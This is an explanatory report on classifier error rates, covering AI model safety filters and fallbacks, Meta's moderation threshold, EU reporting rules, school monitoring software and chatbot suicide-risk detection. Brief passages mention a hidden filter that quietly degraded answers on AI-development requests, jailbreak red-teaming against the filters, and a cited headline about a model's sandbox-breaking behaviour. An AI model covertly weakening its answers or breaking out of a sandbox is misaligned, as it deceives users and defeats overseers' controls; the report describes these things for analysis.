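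### What "under 5% of sessions" means

Anthropic reported at launch that the filters triggered in less than 5% of sessions on average. This figure counts both correct and incorrect flags as a share of all sessions, so it is not a false positive rate, which is the share of harmless sessions that are flagged.

The company did not say what share of sessions were attempts at misuse. Suppose the share was 0.1% and the filters flagged exactly 5% of sessions. Out of 100,000 sessions, 100 would be misuse and the filters would flag 5,000. Even if the filters caught all 100, their precision would be 100 / 5,000, or 2%. In general, precision cannot exceed the prevalence of misuse divided by the share of sessions flagged.

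The next table shows three filters that all flag 5,000 of the 100,000 sessions:

| Misuse sessions caught | Precision | False positive rate | False negative rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 of 100 | 2% | 4.90% | 0% |
| 50 of 100 | 1% | 4.95% | 50% |
| 0 of 100 | 0% | 5.01% | 100% |

When misuse is this rare, the fallback rate is close to the false positive rate. But the fallback rate doesn't measure how much misuse the filter misses, since a perfect filter and a useless one can have the same rate.

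An accident at Anthropic hints at how rare bioweapon-related misuse is. *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (Constantin, 2026) reports that from May 2025 to April 2026, the filters did not run on conversations that about 50,000 people had with Anthropic's models through its human feedback platforms. Anthropic later had another of its models, Claude Sonnet 5, search all 133 million exchanges. It flagged 1,197 transcripts as high risk. Of these, 757 came from Anthropic's own teams, and all but 62 of the other 440 came from deliberate safety testing.

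That leaves one transcript for every 2.1 million exchanges, although the share of transcripts would be higher because a transcript can contain many exchanges. Paid contractors are not typical users, and Claude Sonnet 5 may have missed some cases. Still, 0.1% could be far too high an estimate for attempts to make biological weapons, in which case a filter against them would have a precision far below 2%. Attempts at hacking are probably more common.

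Precision also depends on what counts as a positive. In the system card for a later version of the model, Anthropic defines false positives as uses that the classifier is not intended to block. But the company intends to block many requests from honest people, because virology or drug design can be used for good or harm. Blocking a virologist who is working on a vaccine therefore counts as a true positive. Suppose that 3% of sessions contain such dual-use requests, including all the actual misuse, and that the filters catch every one. By the company's definition, precision is then 3 / 5, or 60%, and the false positive rate is 2 / 97, or 2.1%. If only actual misuse counts as positive, the virologist is a false positive, precision is at most 2%, and the false positive rate is at least 4.9%.

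### Rates per session and rates per query

A session with many queries has many chances to trigger a filter. If each query has a 0.25% chance of a flag, independent of the others, the chance of at least one flag in a session of n queries is

1 − (1 − 0.0025)ⁿ.

The chance of at least one flag is 4.9% in a session of 20 queries and 39% in a session of 200, a number that a long programming task might require. A company could therefore describe the same filter as flagging one in 400 queries or two in five long sessions.

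The share of answers that come from the weaker model can differ from both the per-session and per-query fallback rates. If 50 of 1,000 sessions, each 20 queries long, trigger a fallback at the eleventh query, the fallback rate is 5% per session but only 50 / 20,000, or 0.25%, per query. Each of those 50 sessions stays on the weaker model for its last ten queries, so that model answers 500 of the 20,000 queries, or 2.5%.

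These rates are all averages over very different users. Someone who used Fable 5 to plan meals in June 2026 would rarely have seen a fallback, while a biologist would have seen one almost every time they asked about their work.

### Why a fallback is a cheaper mistake than a refusal

A person who gets a fallback still gets an answer. Suppose refusing a harmless request costs 10 units, falling back on one costs 1, and answering a harmful request with the stronger model costs 1,000. The cost rule gives a threshold of 10 / 1,010, or about 1%, for refusals and 1 / 1,001, or about 0.1%, for fallbacks. The company can therefore justify using fallbacks for requests that are about a tenth as likely to be harmful as those it would refuse.

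But the weaker model may also help an attacker. If its help on a harmful request causes h units of harm, a fallback prevents only 1,000 − h, and the threshold becomes

p ≥ 1 / (1,001 − h).

This is still about 0.1% when h is 50, but about 1% when h is 900, the same as for refusals. Fallback therefore works best when the weaker model is good enough for ordinary users but not for attackers.

A benchmark gives some idea of how much fallbacks reduce performance for legitimate users. Anthropic's *Made with Fable 5.1* reports that Fable 5.1 scored 55.8% with its filters on in Terminal-Bench 4.0, a test of programming tasks, while Mythos 5.1, the same model with looser filters, scored 60.9%. Weaker models completed the tasks that the filters interrupted. The 5.1-point gap could be partly due to chance, but it is larger than the 3.5-point gap between Fable 5.1 and Opus 5, which scored 52.3%.

 

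Fallbacks can also cost money. At launch, Anthropic did not charge for requests that a classifier blocked before any output. By September 2026, it was charging for these blocks in biology, distillation and AI development to discourage coordinated attacks on the filters. It chose these categories because their false positive rates were the lowest, but did not publish the rates.

### How the filters changed between June and November 2026

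Fable 5 also launched with a filter that users could not see. It targeted requests about developing advanced AI models and made Fable 5's answers less effective without switching to another model. Anthropic estimated that this would affect about 0.03% of traffic, as quoted by the software developer Willison (2026). After an outcry, the company apologized and replaced the hidden filter with a visible fallback. It explained that a visible filter has to be more robust because people can probe it to find its limits, while a hidden one can be narrower and make few false positives. In *Anthropic Walks Back Policy That Could Have ‘Sabotaged’ AI Researchers Using Claude*, Willison (2026) welcomed the change but wanted the company to drop this category altogether. Users also cannot report a hidden filter's false positives, because they don't know about them.

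The company then changed its other filters several times:

| Date in 2026 | Change | Reported effect on flags | Reported evidence on misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| June 30 | New cybersecurity classifier | More harmless coding requests flagged | Blocks one known technique in over 99% of cases |
| August 7 | Rewritten biology classifier | About 85% fewer biology fallbacks in testing | Still "generally" triggers on harmful and dual-use research |
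| September | Fable 5.1 | About 60% fewer cybersecurity interventions per session in Claude Code, a programming tool | No critical-severity jailbreak found |
| November | Fable 5.2 | About 55% fewer blocks than Fable 5.1 in early testing | Safeguards described as equally robust |

The June change followed a dispute with the US government. Researchers at Amazon had found a way to make Fable 5 identify software vulnerabilities and, in one case, write code to exploit a vulnerability. On June 12 the government imposed export controls, and Anthropic suspended the model for everyone because it could not check users' nationality. It restored access on July 1 with a classifier trained to block the technique.

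The new classifier may have been a poor choice under the cost rule. In Anthropic's tests, Opus 4.8 could find the same vulnerabilities, so the classifier sends these requests to a model that can also fulfil them, unless Opus's own filters stop them. More programmers with harmless requests also lose access to the stronger model. But the change let Anthropic offer Fable 5 again, which was worth far more to the company than the accuracy of one filter.

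For the August update, Anthropic rewrote the rules for what the classifier should flag, described harmless uses in more detail, and retrained the classifier. People asking about symptoms or lab results should now see far fewer fallbacks, but questions about virology, toxicology and molecular design still trigger them.

Fallbacks can become less frequent for three reasons. The classifier may have become better at telling harmful requests from harmless ones, the company may have raised the threshold, or it may have decided to allow something that it used to block. Only the first reduces false positives without adding misses or changing what counts as a miss. Anthropic attributes the September figure partly to the third, because Fable 5.1 is allowed to look for software vulnerabilities, though not to write exploits for them.

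The company blurs this distinction. It describes the September improvement both as 60% fewer false positives and as around 60% fewer interventions per session, which would be the same only if correct interventions had fallen by the same proportion. In August it applied the 85% figure to all biology fallbacks, but in September it applied it to flags on harmless requests about elementary biology and medicine. Interventions per session can also fall without fewer sessions being affected. If 50 sessions have five interventions each and later have two each, interventions fall by 60% but all 50 sessions are still affected.

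*Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports that cybersecurity blocks fell by about 60% and biology blocks by about 40% for Fable 5.2. If nearly all blocks were in these two categories, an overall fall of 55% means that about three quarters of blocks before the fall concerned cybersecurity (0.75 × 60% + 0.25 × 40% = 55%).

### What is known about misses

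Anthropic's announcements describe tests of the blocking filters but give no miss rate for ordinary use. At launch, Anthropic reported that the filters kept Fable 5 from making any progress on a set of hacking tasks, but those tests included no attempts to evade the filters. An outside partner found that Fable 5 complied with none of its harmful single-message requests, even when the partner used 30 public jailbreak techniques. Outside testers spent more than 1,000 hours looking for a universal jailbreak, which would unlock a wide range of harmful behaviour, but found none. The UK's AI Security Institute did make progress towards one in a short test.

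Such tests can reveal weaknesses, but attackers may use methods that the testers did not try. The catch rate of over 99% applies even more narrowly, because it was measured on a single technique that the classifier had been trained to block.

The closest thing to a miss rate comes from a different safeguard. In *Scaling Misuse Detection with Self-Assessment*, Zhang, Xia and colleagues (2026) had Fable 5 assess each conversation right after it replied. At a false positive rate of 1%, it missed 22% of the conversations that a stronger classifier labeled potentially harmful, and 6% of the high-priority ones.

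These figures measure agreement with another classifier, so they leave out any misuse that both systems miss. They also don't imply high precision. If the stronger classifier flags 100 of 100,000 conversations, self-assessment finds 78 of them and wrongly flags 999 others, for a precision of about 7%. That can be enough for triage, but it would be a weak basis for banning accounts.

Since June, Anthropic has also used the method to find large-scale misuse that its other methods had missed, although some of this misuse may have been of kinds that the blocking filters do not cover.

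In November 2026, Anthropic held back new advanced models from general release rather than release them behind broad filters, as it had done in June. It paused their release so that safety and security measures could keep up (Eadicicco, 2026, *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*). It also delayed training its next model by at least six weeks. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, by Anthropic's chief executive, Amodei (2026), argued that AI companies need to slow down enough to handle the risks. Amodei said that no incident had prompted the decision (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model*).

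The cost rule helps explain why a company might pause a model's release. A more capable model makes each miss more harmful, which lowers the best threshold and increases false positives. At some point the filters would flag so many requests that releasing the model has little value. A pause avoids both kinds of error, but nobody outside the company's access programs can use the model in the meantime.

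### Meta's higher threshold

Meta changed its moderation in response to the opposite complaint, that its filters removed too much. Joel Kaplan, its head of global affairs, announced the change in *More Speech and Fewer Mistakes* on January 7, 2025. In December 2024, Meta had been removing millions of posts and other items a day, less than 1% of everything people posted. Kaplan estimated that one or two in every ten removals may have been mistakes, which would mean a precision of 80% to 90%, or 100,000 to 200,000 wrongful removals per million.

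Meta decided to require much more confidence before its systems removed a post. It would also focus automated detection on illegal content and severe violations, such as terrorism, child sexual exploitation, drugs and fraud. For less severe violations, it would wait for a user to report the post before acting. Chief executive Mark Zuckerberg acknowledged that the company would "catch less bad stuff" but would also remove fewer innocent people's posts.

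Raising the threshold spares borderline posts, but waiting for reports leaves even the most obvious violation untouched until somebody complains. That may never happen in a private group whose members all enjoy insulting a minority.

In its report for the first quarter of 2025, Meta said that enforcement mistakes in the United States had fallen by about half since the previous quarter, while the prevalence of violating content, measured as a share of views rather than posts, had remained largely unchanged in most areas. The two exceptions were on Facebook, where bullying and harassment rose from 0.06–0.07% of views to 0.07–0.08%, and violent and graphic content rose from 0.06–0.07% to about 0.09%. The second change is a relative increase of 29% to 50%.

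In its third-quarter report, Meta put precision at more than 90% on Facebook and more than 87% on Instagram. These figures are at best slightly better than the 80% to 90% that Kaplan had estimated. Mistakes may have halved with so little change in precision because Meta removed less content. If a company makes 100 removals with a precision of 85%, 15 are wrong. If it makes 60 removals with a precision of 88%, about 7 are wrong. The figures also cover different places, since the halving applied only to the United States.

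Critics expected far more harm than Meta reported. The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, estimated in February 2025 that the changes could lead to 277 million more pieces of harmful content a year. This is best read as an upper limit, because the group assumed that Meta would stop proactively looking for violations such as hate speech and bullying. In April 2025, the Oversight Board, which reviews Meta's moderation decisions, criticized the company for announcing the changes hastily and called on it to assess their effects on human rights.

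Meta's prevalence figures cannot settle the dispute over hate speech. The company narrowed its rules on hateful conduct on the same day it raised its threshold, so some posts that used to count as violations no longer did. Prevalence under the new rules could stay flat even if people saw more of what the old rules prohibited. To separate the effects, someone would have to apply the same rules to samples of posts from before and after the change.

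### What European law requires platforms to report

Article 15 of the European Union's Digital Services Act requires online platforms to describe publicly how they use automated moderation, for what purposes and with what safeguards, and to give indicators of its accuracy and possible rate of error. Platforms with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU must report twice a year. They must also break down the accuracy indicators by official EU language, which could reveal poor results in Maltese or Latvian that an average over all languages might hide.

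Article 15 does not prescribe a formula for the error rate. One platform might have people recheck a random sample of removals, which gives an estimate of precision. Another might count how many removals it reversed after users complained, which can make the error rate look much lower. Suppose a platform's systems remove a million posts, 100,000 of them wrongly. If users appeal 5% of the wrong removals and win 80% of those appeals, the platform restores 4,000 posts. Counting reversals gives an error rate of 0.4%, although 10% of the removals were wrong.

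Both methods cover only posts that the system acted on, so they don't measure the false negative rate. To estimate that, the platform would have to label a sample of the posts it left up. The methods also don't give the false positive rate as a share of harmless posts, unless the platform reports how many harmless posts it checked. A platform could therefore report a lower error rate after raising its threshold, even if it missed much more harmful content.

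The Act also requires platforms to report how many notices of illegal content they receive and what they do about them, which gives a partial measure of misses. Each justified notice identifies a post that automated screening did not remove. But people report only what they see and recognize as illegal, and much of what a platform bans is legal, so these notices don't cover it. The number of notices also rises when a platform makes reporting easier, even if its classifier misses no more than before.

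## Alerts that go to a person: youth forums, schools, chatbots and aid work

Some classifiers only bring a text to a person's attention. A false alarm then takes a few minutes of a counsellor's or analyst's time, while a miss can leave a suicidal teenager without help. Organisations that use such alerts therefore usually want high recall. Whether they achieve it depends on how many alerts their staff can read and what the staff do next.

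### How many hours a threshold costs

Suppose a helpline receives 10,000 messages a day, and 100 of them (1%) come from people at risk. At one threshold, its classifier finds 80% of these with a false positive rate of 5%. If the scores for at-risk messages and for all others follow bell curves of equal width, a lower threshold would find 95% with a false positive rate of 20%. Assume a reviewer needs three minutes for each alert.

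| | Lower threshold | Higher threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Recall | 95% | 80% |
| False positive rate | 20% | 5% |
| True alerts per day | 95 | 80 |
| False alarms per day | 1,980 | 495 |
| Precision | 4.6% | 14% |
| Reviewer hours per day | 104 | 29 |

The lower threshold finds 15 more messages from people at risk and adds 75 hours of reading, or five hours for each extra message. A helpline might well think that worthwhile, but it would need 13 reviewers on eight-hour shifts instead of four.

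If there are only four reviewers, they may reach fewer people at risk with the lower threshold than with the higher one. They can read 640 alerts a day, or 31% of the 2,075 that the lower threshold produces. If they read alerts in order of arrival, they reach about 29 of the 100 people at risk. With the higher threshold, they read every alert and reach 80. Sorting the alerts by score would avoid most of this loss.

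The recall of the whole process is therefore a product:

recall of the classifier × share of true alerts that someone reads × share of those that the reader recognises.

### An aid group gives up its recall target

Insecurity Insight, which collects news about violence that affects aid workers, hospitals and schools, has a published record of this trade-off. Its experts check each article before they use it. In *Operationalizing AI for Good*, Abilov, Zhang and colleagues (2025) describe how they built the organisation a new classifier for relevant articles in English, French and Arabic.

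The group first asked for recall of at least 85%, so that it would miss few relevant articles. The researchers met that target for English with a threshold of 0.184. They also added GDELT, a large open database of news, as a source. Then they ran the new system alongside the old one for two weeks and had people label 1,000 of the GDELT articles. At the planned threshold, the experts would have had 951 English articles a week to review instead of 46. The researchers offered these options:

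| Threshold | Recall | Precision | English articles to review per week |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.184 | 85% | 78.5% | 951 |
| 0.646 | 79% | 80.2% | 803 |
| 0.943 | 53.2% | 85.4% | 484 |
| 0.951 | 40.5% | 90.3% | 367 |

Insecurity Insight chose the last row, replacing the recall target with a minimum precision of 90%. Recall fell to less than half the group's original target.

The group had too many true positives to read, and false alarms were only a small part of the problem. By the table's figures, raising the threshold from 0.184 to 0.951 saved the experts 584 articles a week, but about 415 of those (71%) were relevant. The scores were also little help in choosing which articles to drop, because about 70% were relevant in every band between the four thresholds. Ranking articles by the seriousness of the event might have served the group better than setting a minimum precision.

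Four months after the launch, the experts could not keep up with even the reduced load. The system flagged 326 English articles in a typical week. People checked 142 of them and confirmed 131, a precision of 92%. If recall was still 40.5% and they picked articles to check without regard to relevance, they reached about 18% of the relevant English articles the system had collected.

Yet the group was better off than before, confirming 154 relevant articles a week in the three languages, up from 43 under the old system, for about three times as much checking. The new system searched 10,550 articles a week and the old one only 450, so a small share of the new pool contained more relevant articles than nearly all of the old one. Because the two systems searched different texts, their recall figures can't be compared directly.

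The reviewers also introduced errors. The F1 score for English articles about food security fell from 0.68 in testing to 0.01 in live use. Abilov and colleagues traced much of the drop to reviewers who had unclear instructions and left out the label. When reviewers' decisions serve as the reference labels, a correct label from the classifier counts as a false positive if the reviewer missed it.

### How school monitoring software works

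Thousands of US school districts use software that scans what students write. Gaggle, one of the best-known systems, covers about 6 million students in roughly 1,500 districts. An investigation by The Seattle Times and The Associated Press, published by The Hechinger Report in 2025, describes how it works. A machine learning model scans everything students type or search for on school laptops, at any hour, and on their own devices when they log into a school account. It sends a screenshot of any sign of self-harm, suicide, bullying or violence to Gaggle's reviewers, who alert the school if they think the matter may be serious. If the danger seems imminent, they phone school officials, and in rare cases where nobody answers, they may ask the police to check on the student.

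O'Daffer and Bloss (2025), in *School-Based Online Surveillance of Youth*, examined the websites of 14 companies that monitor students online. Ten advertised automatic flagging with AI, but only six mentioned a team of people who review the flags. Twelve monitored students around the clock, and two offered to respond to crises themselves, which could include calling the police at their own discretion.

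### What the records from Lawrence show

The school district in Lawrence, Kansas, started using Gaggle in November 2023. In the first few weeks, the system made 408 detections and sent the district 188 alerts, according to the Lawrence Journal-World's *New security system that monitors students’ computer use has ‘inundated’ district*. Only nine of the alerts were in the most urgent category, which includes warning signs of suicide and violence. About 95% were "questionable content" that staff could review later. Gaggle made far fewer detections than the district's older keyword filter, which was still running and produced 546,572 over the same period.

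Staff still felt overwhelmed. Many had expected alerts to be rare, and the mental health teams who received them had not had the training. Alerts arrived at night and at weekends. Kansas law also requires parents' consent before a school evaluates a student's mental health, so the teams could do little about a possible suicide risk until they had reached the parents. The superintendent apologised to the staff but said he believed some alerts had saved students' lives.

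The best figures on false alarms come from a later ten-month period, when Gaggle sent Lawrence more than 1,200 alerts. School officials judged almost two thirds of them to be non-issues, according to an Associated Press analysis of the district's records (Lurye, 2025, *Schools are using AI to spy on students*), so precision was a little over a third. More than 200 of the false alarms, or about a quarter, came from homework. One student said the system had flagged her for editing a friend's college essay that contained the words "mental health".

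If Gaggle's staff screened these alerts as the company describes, the model alone must have had even lower precision. School officials supplied the reference labels, and they may call an alert a non-issue because they already know about the student's problem or because they misjudge it. Even so, one real concern in three alerts compares well with the helpline in the example above, and about four alerts a day is not many for a whole district.

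Nobody has published a comparable figure for misses. A district could count how many students who attempted suicide or attacked someone had triggered an alert beforehand, but this would leave out crises that nobody recorded. Owasso, a district in Oklahoma, received close to 1,000 alerts in the 2023–24 school year, including 281 about suicide and 168 about harassment. Its officials told the reporters they believed the software had saved lives but did not track how well it worked. That same year, an Owasso student died by suicide after relentless bullying. Federal investigators later found that the district had responded to some families' reports of harassment with "deliberate indifference", a problem that a classifier could not have fixed.

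Even existing records can be difficult to get. The Lawrence district wanted almost $13,000 to process student journalists' requests for records about the software. According to the Lawrence Journal-World's *Lawrence school district has to pay student plaintiffs $113,000 in attorney fees* (2026), a federal judge found in 2026 that the district had not acted in good faith and ordered it to pay about $113,000 in legal fees and costs. Nine current and former students had sued the district in August 2025, alleging that the monitoring amounted to illegal searches. The main lawsuit was still going on in July 2026.

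The district has since replaced Gaggle with ManagedMethods, which it uses only to look for self-harm, threats or violence, and inappropriate images in students' Google accounts, according to the Lawrence Journal-World's *School district replaces Gaggle with new monitoring software without board vote*. Narrowing the positive class in this way can reduce the number of alerts without changing the threshold, but failing to flag bullying without threats, for example, no longer counts as a miss.

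### What a false alarm costs a student

The case for high recall rests on the assumption that false alarms do little harm, which is true for many students. A counsellor in Vancouver, Washington, told the reporters that alerts gave her a chance to meet students she did not know. But the harm depends on how adults respond to the alert.

In August 2023 a 13-year-old girl in Tennessee made a joke about killing Mexicans on Thursday, in reply to friends who had been teasing her about her tan and calling her Mexican. Gaggle's software flagged the message. Police arrested her the same morning. According to her family's lawsuit, they strip-searched her and did not let her parents speak to her until the next day. A court then ordered eight weeks of house arrest. Tennessee requires schools to report any threat of mass violence to the police, so the staff had little discretion. Gaggle's chief executive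 said the school had not used the software as intended, and that he wished it had treated the joke as a teachable moment.

In Polk County, Florida, nearly 500 Gaggle alerts over four years led to 72 involuntary hospitalisations for psychiatric evaluation, or about one for every seven alerts. Some may have saved a life, but a lawyer at the Southern Poverty Law Center told Lurye that many children remember such an evaluation as traumatic. The district has not said in how many of the 72 cases the child was found to be in danger.

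Under the cost rule, if missing a student at risk is 100 times as bad as an unnecessary chat with a counsellor, the school should send an alert when the probability of risk is at least 1/101, or about 1%. If an arrest or a forced hospital stay is 20 times as bad as an unnecessary chat, the threshold for that step is 20/120, or about 17%. A school can justify a low threshold for alerts only if people apply a much higher one before they take drastic action.

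Some false alarms also expose private information about students. Reporters who read documents that Vancouver schools had released by accident found that alerts had potentially outed at least six students to school officials as gay or transgender. The schools of Durham, North Carolina, stopped using Gaggle in 2023, partly for this reason.

Students who know about the software may also stop writing where it scans. A girl in Owasso stopped searching for anything personal on her school laptop, including questions about her period. Another Vancouver counsellor, who asked not to be named, said Gaggle was good at catching suicide and self-harm, but students found workarounds once they knew it was flagging them. The classifier could then miss more of the students in trouble, even if its recall on the texts it scans stayed the same.

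### Have the alerts saved lives?

Lawrence officials say Gaggle has detected dozens of imminent threats of suicide or violence. A former superintendent near Seattle described a student, possibly a victim of trafficking, who deliberately wrote messages for the software to find. These accounts are good evidence that alerts sometimes identify students who need help. They cannot show how many of those students would have died without an alert, or how many would have told someone anyway.

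No independent research has shown that the software lowers suicide rates or reduces violence, according to The Hechinger Report. A 2023 study by the research organisation RAND found only "scant evidence" of either benefits or risks. Benjamin Boudreaux, one of the RAND researchers, said that more alerts will not prevent suicides in a school that has too few counsellors. Vancouver pays $328,036 for three years of Gaggle, about the cost of one extra counsellor. The relevant question for a school is therefore whether the software helps students more than that counsellor would, and nobody appears to have tested this.

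### Signs of suicide risk in conversations with chatbots

The positive class is much rarer for AI companies. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) estimates that 0.05% of messages contain signs of suicidal thoughts or intent, and that 0.15% of users active in a given week show explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent. For every 100 million weekly users, that is 150,000 people.

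At this prevalence, false alarms easily outnumber true ones. Of a million messages, 500 would be positive. A detector with 90% recall and a 1% false positive rate would find 450 of them and wrongly flag 9,995 others, for a precision of about 4%. OpenAI says in a footnote that it has to tolerate some false positives to get useful recall, but it has not published the detector's recall or precision. The rarity also makes the prevalence estimate sensitive to small errors, because a detector that wrongly flagged only 0.05% of harmless messages would add about as many false cases as there are real ones.

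What follows a flag varies with the product:

- **A helpline message.** Anthropic runs a classifier on conversations with its chatbot Claude and shows users a banner with crisis contacts when it detects a possible risk. It deliberately flags fiction about suicide too. A novelist can ignore a banner, so this false alarm costs very little.
- **Notice to a parent.** If a teenager has linked their ChatGPT account to a parent's, a small team reviews any signs of self-harm that the system detects and contacts the parent if it sees acute distress. In OpenAI's *Introducing parental controls* (2025), the company says it would rather sometimes raise a false alarm than stay silent.
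- **Notice to a friend.** Since May 2026, adults have been able to nominate someone for ChatGPT to contact. The system first tells the user that it may do so. Reviewers then look at the case, and the friend receives a short notice without any of the conversation. OpenAI aims to finish its review in under an hour (the figure comes from OpenAI's *Introducing Trusted Contact in ChatGPT* (2026)).

Notifying a parent can cause more harm than showing a banner if, for example, the teenager was writing about being gay in a hostile home. Human review before the notice is sent should reduce mistaken notices, but OpenAI does not report how many alerts its reviewers dismiss.

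Anthropic reports that Claude Opus 4.5 responded appropriately to 98.6% of clearly risky requests, and OpenAI reports that its updated GPT-5 model scored 91% on difficult conversations about suicide. Both figures measure how well the chatbot replied to test messages. They are not error rates for the classifier, because they don't measure how often it flagged a person at risk.

### One chatbot with published error rates

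Stronger evidence comes from Ash, a chatbot for mental health support. Its conversational model gives crisis contacts to people who seem to need them, and a separate classifier checks for signs of suicide risk and self-harm. *Beyond Simulations* (Stamatis, Meyerhoff and colleagues, 2026) audited 20,000 randomly chosen conversations from September and December 2025. Four of the six researchers work for Ash's maker, Slingshot AI.

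The researchers had a language model judge each conversation four times. It flagged 800 conversations, and Ash's classifier had already caught 456 of them. Clinicians read the other 344 and confirmed signs of risk in 80. In 77 of those 80, the chatbot had given the user crisis contacts anyway. The three failures all concerned self-harm without suicidal intent, and one depended on an ambiguous use of the abbreviation "SH" at the end of the conversation.

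The study does not report the classifier's recall directly, but these counts set an upper limit on it. If all 456 conversations it caught were real cases, it found 456 of the 536 cases among those 800 conversations, or 85%. The true figure may be much lower. In a random sample of 600 conversations, clinicians found six real cases, which suggests about 200 in all 20,000. If the classifier missed 80 of those 200, its recall was about 60%, although six cases are far too few for a firm estimate.

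Ash did better as a whole because its two safeguards work in parallel, so a user goes without crisis contacts only if both fail. Gaggle's model and reviewers work in sequence, so a student's message reaches the school only if both pass it on. Adding a reviewer to such a sequence can improve precision but can only lower recall.

The audit's judge also made few errors in the random sample. It flagged all six real cases and five of the other 594 conversations, which gives a false positive rate of 0.8% and a precision of 55%. With only six real cases, the confidence interval for its recall runs from 54% to 100%.

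Users can evade such systems without meaning to. One Ash user had explained a private code in which shapes stood for self-harm and colours for levels of risk. When later messages used only the code, the classifier did not flag them. A classifier that also reads earlier messages is more likely to catch such cases. *Risk Governance for Generative AI Mental Health Support* (2026) describes such a design, with a second check meant to separate real risk from metaphor, exaggeration and memories of past crises.

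A second check could help the helpline in the earlier example. Suppose the helpline sets the lower threshold and the check forwards 95% of the true alerts and 20% of the false ones. Reviewers would then receive 90 true alerts and 396 false alarms a day and need about 24 hours in total to read them. They would find more people in less time than with the higher threshold alone. But people sometimes express a real intention as a joke, and the check may discard those messages.

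### When the reviewer's threshold is the one that matters

A human reviewer can also see a correct alert and decide not to escalate it. In June 2025, OpenAI's system flagged a ChatGPT account for possible violence. Human reviewers banned the account but did not tell the police, because they saw no sign of credible and imminent planning. Eight months later, according to police, the account's owner killed eight people and injured about 25 in Tumbler Ridge, Canada. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Flagged Canada Suspect Eight Months Before Mass Shooting* (2026) was among the first reports of the case.

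OpenAI's vice-president of global policy, O'Leary (2026), wrote to Canada's AI minister that the company had since loosened its criteria for referring cases to the police. A user no longer has to discuss the target, means and timing of an attack, and OpenAI would refer this account if it found it today. The company found a second account belonging to the attacker only after the attacker's name became public. The new criteria are voluntary, and Canada had no law that required AI companies to report threats (The Next Web, 2026).

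The case shows that a miss can happen after the classifier has flagged an account. It is much weaker evidence on where to set the threshold for referral, since we know about this account only because of what its owner did later. OpenAI has not said how many similar accounts it banned whose owners harmed nobody. Under the looser criteria, it would refer more of those people to the police too.

### Unwanted advice on a youth forum

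Kuber and colleagues intend their detector of distorted thinking to help moderators at De Kindertelefoon. It could point them to posts where a young person might benefit from help seeing a situation differently. The researchers warn that the software should never replace trained professionals.

Distorted thinking is common on the forum, where annotators found it in 39% of the labelled posts. With the error rates of Empath, the method with the highest recall in the doubly labelled sample, the detector would flag about 48% of all posts. Moderators would still have to read about half the posts, and the flags would not show which ones were urgent. The detector would also miss distortions near the end of very long posts, because the model cuts off texts after 512 tokens (words or parts of words).

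Kuber and colleagues worry that adolescents could become frustrated or distressed if a service repeatedly sent them advice automatically, without involving moderators, although they did not test this. Even a fairly low error rate adds up for someone who posts often. If each harmless post has a 5% chance of triggering advice, independent of the others, a person who writes 20 such posts has a 64% chance of receiving it at least once (1 − 0.95²⁰).

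In practice, errors would probably cluster on the same people. A teenager whose classmates really do exclude them might write about it every week, each time in words that resemble a distortion. Advice to question the thought could feel like disbelief, and each repetition would make this worse. A detector that classifies each post separately will repeat the mistake, which a moderator who has read the earlier posts can avoid. A service that automates such messages should at least limit how often one person receives them.

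### Do false alarms make reviewers miss true ones?

People who dismiss 20 false alarms for every true one will probably start to dismiss some true ones as well. In the helpline example, the lower threshold passes on 95 true alerts and the higher one passes on 80. Even with enough staff to read everything, the lower threshold helps more people only if its reviewers recognise true alerts more than 84% as often (80 / 95) as reviewers at the higher threshold do. If reviewers recognise 75% of true alerts at the lower threshold and 95% at the higher one, they find 71 people at the lower threshold and 76 at the higher one.

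The deployments described here do not supply the real percentages. Lawrence's records prove that staff received more alerts than they were prepared for, but nobody counted the true alerts they overlooked. The deployments do show how organisations react to overload. Lawrence adjusted its settings to reduce false alarms, and Insecurity Insight raised its threshold but still left more than half of its flagged articles unread.

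Between their two samples, the Ash researchers tightened their rule for flagging conversations. In September they flagged a conversation if the judge marked it in any of its four runs, and in December they required at least three marks. They seem to have lost little by this. Applied to the September sample, the stricter rule would have removed 318 of the 576 flags and kept all three known cases in which both of Ash's safeguards had failed.

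Services could measure reviewer fatigue directly by hiding known positives among the alerts, as was done with annotators in the Twitter audit. If reviewers caught 95% of the planted cases on quiet days and 75% on busy ones, the service would know it had set its threshold too low for its staff. The planted cases would have to be as subtle as real ones, and the service would have to make sure nobody contacted a parent or the police about a fictional person.
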